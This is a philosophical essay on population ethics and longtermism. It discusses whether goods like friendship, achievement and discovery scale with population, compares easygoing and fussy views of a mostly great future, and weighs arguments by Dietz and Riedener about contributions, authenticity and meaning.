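*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a reader's comments on that paper, points out that the paper seems to confuse individual benefit with population size. The paper defines a super-beneficiary as an individual who benefits more efficiently than humans, but the first reason it gives for expecting such beings is that digital minds will be easy to reproduce. Easy copying makes a population larger without making anyone's life better. The objection doesn't apply to the paper's other reasons, but the distinction matters because some goods increase with the number of people and others mainly with how each person lives.

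### A million times the resources

The total number of friendships and personal achievements can grow roughly in line with the population, but the number of close friends each person has can't, because friendship takes time and attention. Some goods hardly grow at all. Only one person or team can be the first to prove a theorem, and no future sculptor can make another statue by Michelangelo.

Suppose a small world has 10,000 people, each with five close friends and three major achievements. Its people have made 100 of the 400 fundamental discoveries open to them and preserved 50 objects from the world's founding. Its resources then grow a millionfold, and it can use them either to support a million times as many people or to make the existing people richer. Assume each of the richer people, with unlimited leisure and help, could have ten close friends and thirty major achievements. For the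 totals, count each friendship and personal achievement as 1, and each discovery and founding object as 100.

| | At first | A million times as many people | The same people, a million times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10 billion | 10,000 |
| Close friendships | 25,000 | 25 billion | 50,000 |
| Major personal achievements | 30,000 | 30 billion | 300,000 |
| First discoveries | 100 | 400 | 400 |
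| Objects from the founding | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total value | 70,000 | About 55 billion | 395,000 |
| Value per person | 7 | 5.5 | 39.5 |

Adding more people makes the total about 786,000 times larger, while making the same people wealthier makes it less than six times larger. Someone who holds the total view should therefore choose the larger population, while someone who holds the average view should choose the richer one and would regard the larger population as a change for the worse. The share of people who make a fundamental discovery starts at one in a hundred and falls to one in 25 million in the world of ten billion, even when every discovery has been made.

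The weights are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The larger world can have at most four times as many first discoveries, whatever each is worth, so its size adds little for anyone who cares mainly about discoveries. Historical objects scale better than they seem to, because each new settlement will in time have its own founders and old buildings to cherish. Even the friendships may count for less on the Saturation View if the new lives closely resemble one another.

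The limits on what one person can enjoy also make compromise easier. People who can keep up only a few close friendships, for example, would not lose very much if most of a much larger future's resources went to others. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. They estimate that the third option would be about 99.99% as good as the best option on the total view, and perhaps over 90% as good as the best option for humans. If total resources grew a millionfold, that 0.01% would still be a hundred times what humans have now.

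### Easygoing and fussy views

Longtermism is the view that shaping the far future is a key moral priority. If the number of friendships and achievements can grow with the population, accepting an objective list theory is no reason to think that the size of the future is unimportant. A longtermist still has to decide whether to work mainly on ensuring that there is a future or on making it good.

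*No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for Forethought, argues that there is more to gain from making the future good. It compares possible futures with a best feasible future, one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. A future is "mostly great" if it has at least half that value, and a eutopia if it has at least 90%. These fractions are defined through gambles, so a future has half the value of the best if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best and extinction.

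Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people with freedom, peace, diverse cultures and an unspoiled Earth. On an easygoing view, this future and many others are at least mostly great, while on a fussy view only a narrow range of futures are. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy, for reasons that depend on whether value has an upper limit.

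Humanity might be able to reach 20 billion galaxies. If value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to resources, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would then have one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others, so a future close to the best would have to put its resources to nearly the best possible use. In one survey they cite, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what an advanced civilisation could produce, since it relies on people's memories and concerns intensity rather than value. It is also unclear whether the best friendships surpass ordinary good ones by nearly as much as the most intense pleasures surpass ordinary ones.

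A view that limits the value of the whole universe is about as fussy in practice as one without a limit if the universe is vast and full of other civilisations. Humanity can then affect only a tiny part of the total value, and over such a small range, even a curve that eventually flattens out is almost a straight line.

The limit could apply instead to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose *g* solar systems full of good lives are worth *g*/(*g* + 1), so one common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 and the total can never exceed 1, and that bad lives subtract value by the same formula. If humanity settles 10²² solar systems and one of them is terrible, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad −0.5, so the future is only about half as good as it could have been. With nine terrible systems, it is worth about 0.1. On this view, once many systems are full of good lives, adding more barely increases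 the future's value, but even a tiny proportion of terrible ones can remove most of it.

If the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the formula, those nine systems make no noticeable difference, and the view is easygoing. But suppose a million galaxies of suffering and a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancel out. Adding one happy solar system would then raise the future's value from 0 to 0.5, making it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reasonably find this hard to believe.

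They concede that a fussy view without an upper limit can seem fanatical too. On such a view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Anyone who is more confident in choosing the utopia than in any theory of value can take this as a reason to reject the fussy view. The residents of a common-sense utopia also have wonderful lives whatever happens in other galaxies. A low score on the fussy view means only that there could have been much more of the same or something much better.

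Someone unsure which view is right might average their scores. In the essay's example, a common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on one view and 0.8 on two others, averaging about 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that more plausible ways of comparing the views make this gap larger on the unbounded view, which would give that view more influence on the result.

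### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the value of the future might be the mathematical product of many factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A society could then lose most of its value by getting one badly wrong, even if its citizens were satisfied. The possible mistakes they list include mistreating digital minds, filling the future with identical lives and adopting the wrong theory of well-being.

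If a future's value is the product of ten factors and each scores 0.8 out of 1, its value is about 0.11. If nine factors score 1 and the tenth scores 0.1, its value is 0.1. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider five independent factors, each equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then has a value of about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, while the top 0.1% score above about 0.48.

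This helps explain how a planner could produce billions of friendships and still miss most of the possible value. Suppose friendship scores 0.9, but self-direction scores 0.1 because nobody has had a fair chance to question their values. The product is only 0.09, and more friendships of the same kind wouldn't raise it much.

But the model's conclusions depend heavily on whether its five factors are independent. If they are, their product is above 0.5 less than 0.1% of the time. If all five always had the same score, because a wise society tends to get most things right and a foolish one most things wrong, the figure would be about 13%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because getting one factor right can help with another. Freedom of thought, for example, makes it easier to notice that a society is mistreating its digital minds.

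It is also unclear why the factors should multiply. Many objective list theorists would simply add friendship and achievement, so a hermit who wrote great books would have a good life that lacked friendship. If the two goods multiplied, having no friends would reduce the value of the hermit's life to zero. And because gambles define the scale, anyone who gives a score of 0.11 to a future that reaches 0.8 on all ten factors should prefer a 12% chance of perfection, with an 88% chance of extinction, to a guarantee of that future. Few people would prefer the gamble, so the model is more plausible for factors that can ruin everything, such as widespread torture, than as a general account of how good things combine.

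If the future is likely to fall far short of the best, longtermists may have more to gain from improving it than from preventing extinction. In the essay's illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and a surviving future would on average have 10% of the best feasible value, so the expected value is 8%. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times larger. But the larger gain may be harder to obtain, because people may have a fair idea of how to make a pandemic less likely and very little idea of how to improve friendship a million years from now.

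### When there are enough lives

Contributions create a different problem for longtermism. Dietz argues that if people run out of chances to make the world better, additional generations may add less value than longtermists suppose.

Dietz starts from the common feeling that some number of good lives would be enough. Once everyone on Earth is doing well, spreading across the galaxy seems optional. One could account for this feeling by saying that each additional life adds less value, but one would then have to explain why. This view also has the odd implication, which the Saturation View can share, that happy people in the distant past or on other planets would make humanity's survival less important. One could instead deny that creating happy people makes the world better at all, but then an empty universe would be no worse than one full of flourishing lives.

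Dietz proposes that a new life can add to the value of the world only if the person makes a significant contribution. Early generations cure diseases and discover the laws of physics, so it is good that they exist. Later generations may be just as happy, but if they have nothing important left to contribute, creating them does not improve the world. This explains why there might be enough lives without Dietz having to choose an arbitrary number. It also makes the point about aliens a little less strange, since a universe with many earlier civilisations is more likely to already contain the discoveries and artworks.

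How much this matters for extinction risk depends on when the contributions run out. Suppose a project would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, and the future could contain 10¹⁶ people. If every life counts, the project is worth ten billion lives in expectation. If only the first 10¹² people can make contributions, it is worth a million, still far more than a programme that would certainly save 10,000 people today. If only the next billion people can contribute, the future lives are worth 1,000. Preventing the deaths of the eight billion people already alive adds 8,000, for a total of 9,000, so the programme that saves 10,000 is slightly better. Dietz concludes only that preventing extinction might need a somewhat higher chance of success to be the best thing to do.

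Friendship may also keep contributions from running out. Dietz counts benefiting someone who would exist regardless of what you did as a contribution. Ben benefits his friend Anna, who would exist without him, so his life adds to the value of the world, and hers does for the same reason. A machine can't replace Ben, because Anna wants him in particular. If these benefits are significant enough, a billion pairs of friends could all contribute, even in a world with nothing left to cure or discover.

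Dietz might reply that only the difference all agents make together matters. The planner created both friends, so the planner and the friends together have not helped anyone who would have existed anyway. But earlier generations created almost everyone a doctor has ever cured, so if this reply ruled out Ben's contribution to Anna's life, it would also rule out most medicine.

### Caring about people we cannot imagine

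Even if a larger future would contain vastly more of these goods, people alive today might have good reason not to devote their lives to it. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener opposes the strong claim that what we ought to do depends almost entirely on the very long term, but he accepts that we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now.

Riedener doesn't think distance in time matters in itself. If the universe froze tonight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, you would have just as much reason to buy a present for your partner's birthday tomorrow. The weaker ties between distant generations don't solve the problem either, since people should care a good deal even about contemporaries they have no ties to.

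His first argument is about authenticity. Leah teaches Zen in Melbourne, but she finds meditation tedious, doesn't really understand the philosophy, and feels at home only in her dance classes. Riedener thinks her life is inauthentic because she acts on values she doesn't genuinely appreciate. To appreciate something genuinely, a person has to care about it and respond to what makes it good.

Riedener assumes an objective list theory and that life in a million years will be radically different from ours. Perhaps people will enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around an audience that can sense magnetic fields. Nobody now could appreciate a performance, and the real goods of the far future may be even harder to imagine. So people who act for that future can aim only at whatever will make those lives good, without knowing what it is. By contrast, someone who donates to a charity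 today doesn't know exactly whom she will help, but she knows what friendship and education are worth.

Her ignorance may be less of a problem than Riedener suggests. A grandfather who can't stand the trombone may still pay for his granddaughter's lessons, and this is authentic because he cares about her, even if he doesn't appreciate everything she does. Riedener could answer that the grandfather knows her, while nobody knows anyone who will live in a million years. That is a real difference, but the same is true of strangers alive today. People who support freedom of religion abroad need not appreciate every religion, since they value people's freedom to choose their own. Someone who tries to leave distant generations free to find their own goods can be just as sincere.

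The second argument is about meaning. Egan donates to a sperm bank in Buenos Aires, and Djamila brings up the resulting child, Imani, teaching her to love the accordion and helping her through difficulties with her friends. Imani has an excellent life. When Egan meets her, he says that her happiness gives his life as much meaning as it gives Djamila's. Riedener thinks he is wrong, even if he had good reason to expect Imani to be happy, because a good thing adds more meaning to a person's life the more it expresses their character, values and talents. Anyone who helps people in the far future will be more like Egan than Djamila, because countless other causes will shape those people's lives.

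A planner who supplies conditions without choosing people's lives for them is also in Egan's position, by choice. If friendships and achievements depend on the choices of the people who have them, they can't express the planner's character as fully as Imani's upbringing expresses Djamila's character. The planner's own life may have less meaning as a result, but that is hardly an objection to the lives the planner makes possible.

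Riedener also has to account for the number of future people. If people today count 100,000 times as much as people in the far future, an action that would affect a quadrillion future people in expectation still counts as much as one that would affect ten billion people now. He therefore argues that nearby concerns should sometimes take priority, however many future people are at stake. His example is Kaya, an Eritrean politician with a gift for improving schools. If she chose her job, spending and votes for the sake of the far future, and used everything else only to break ties, she would be cut off from almost everything she understands and can directly affect.

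This argument defends Kaya's career persuasively, at least for someone who accepts an objective list theory. As Riedener admits, a hedonist can appreciate future pleasure without knowing what will cause it. The argument also addresses only how much of their lives people should give to the far future, not how good that future would be. If astronomers found an asteroid that would destroy humanity in 10,000 years and could deflect it cheaply today, their inability to enjoy schmusic would not be a reason to leave the asteroid alone.
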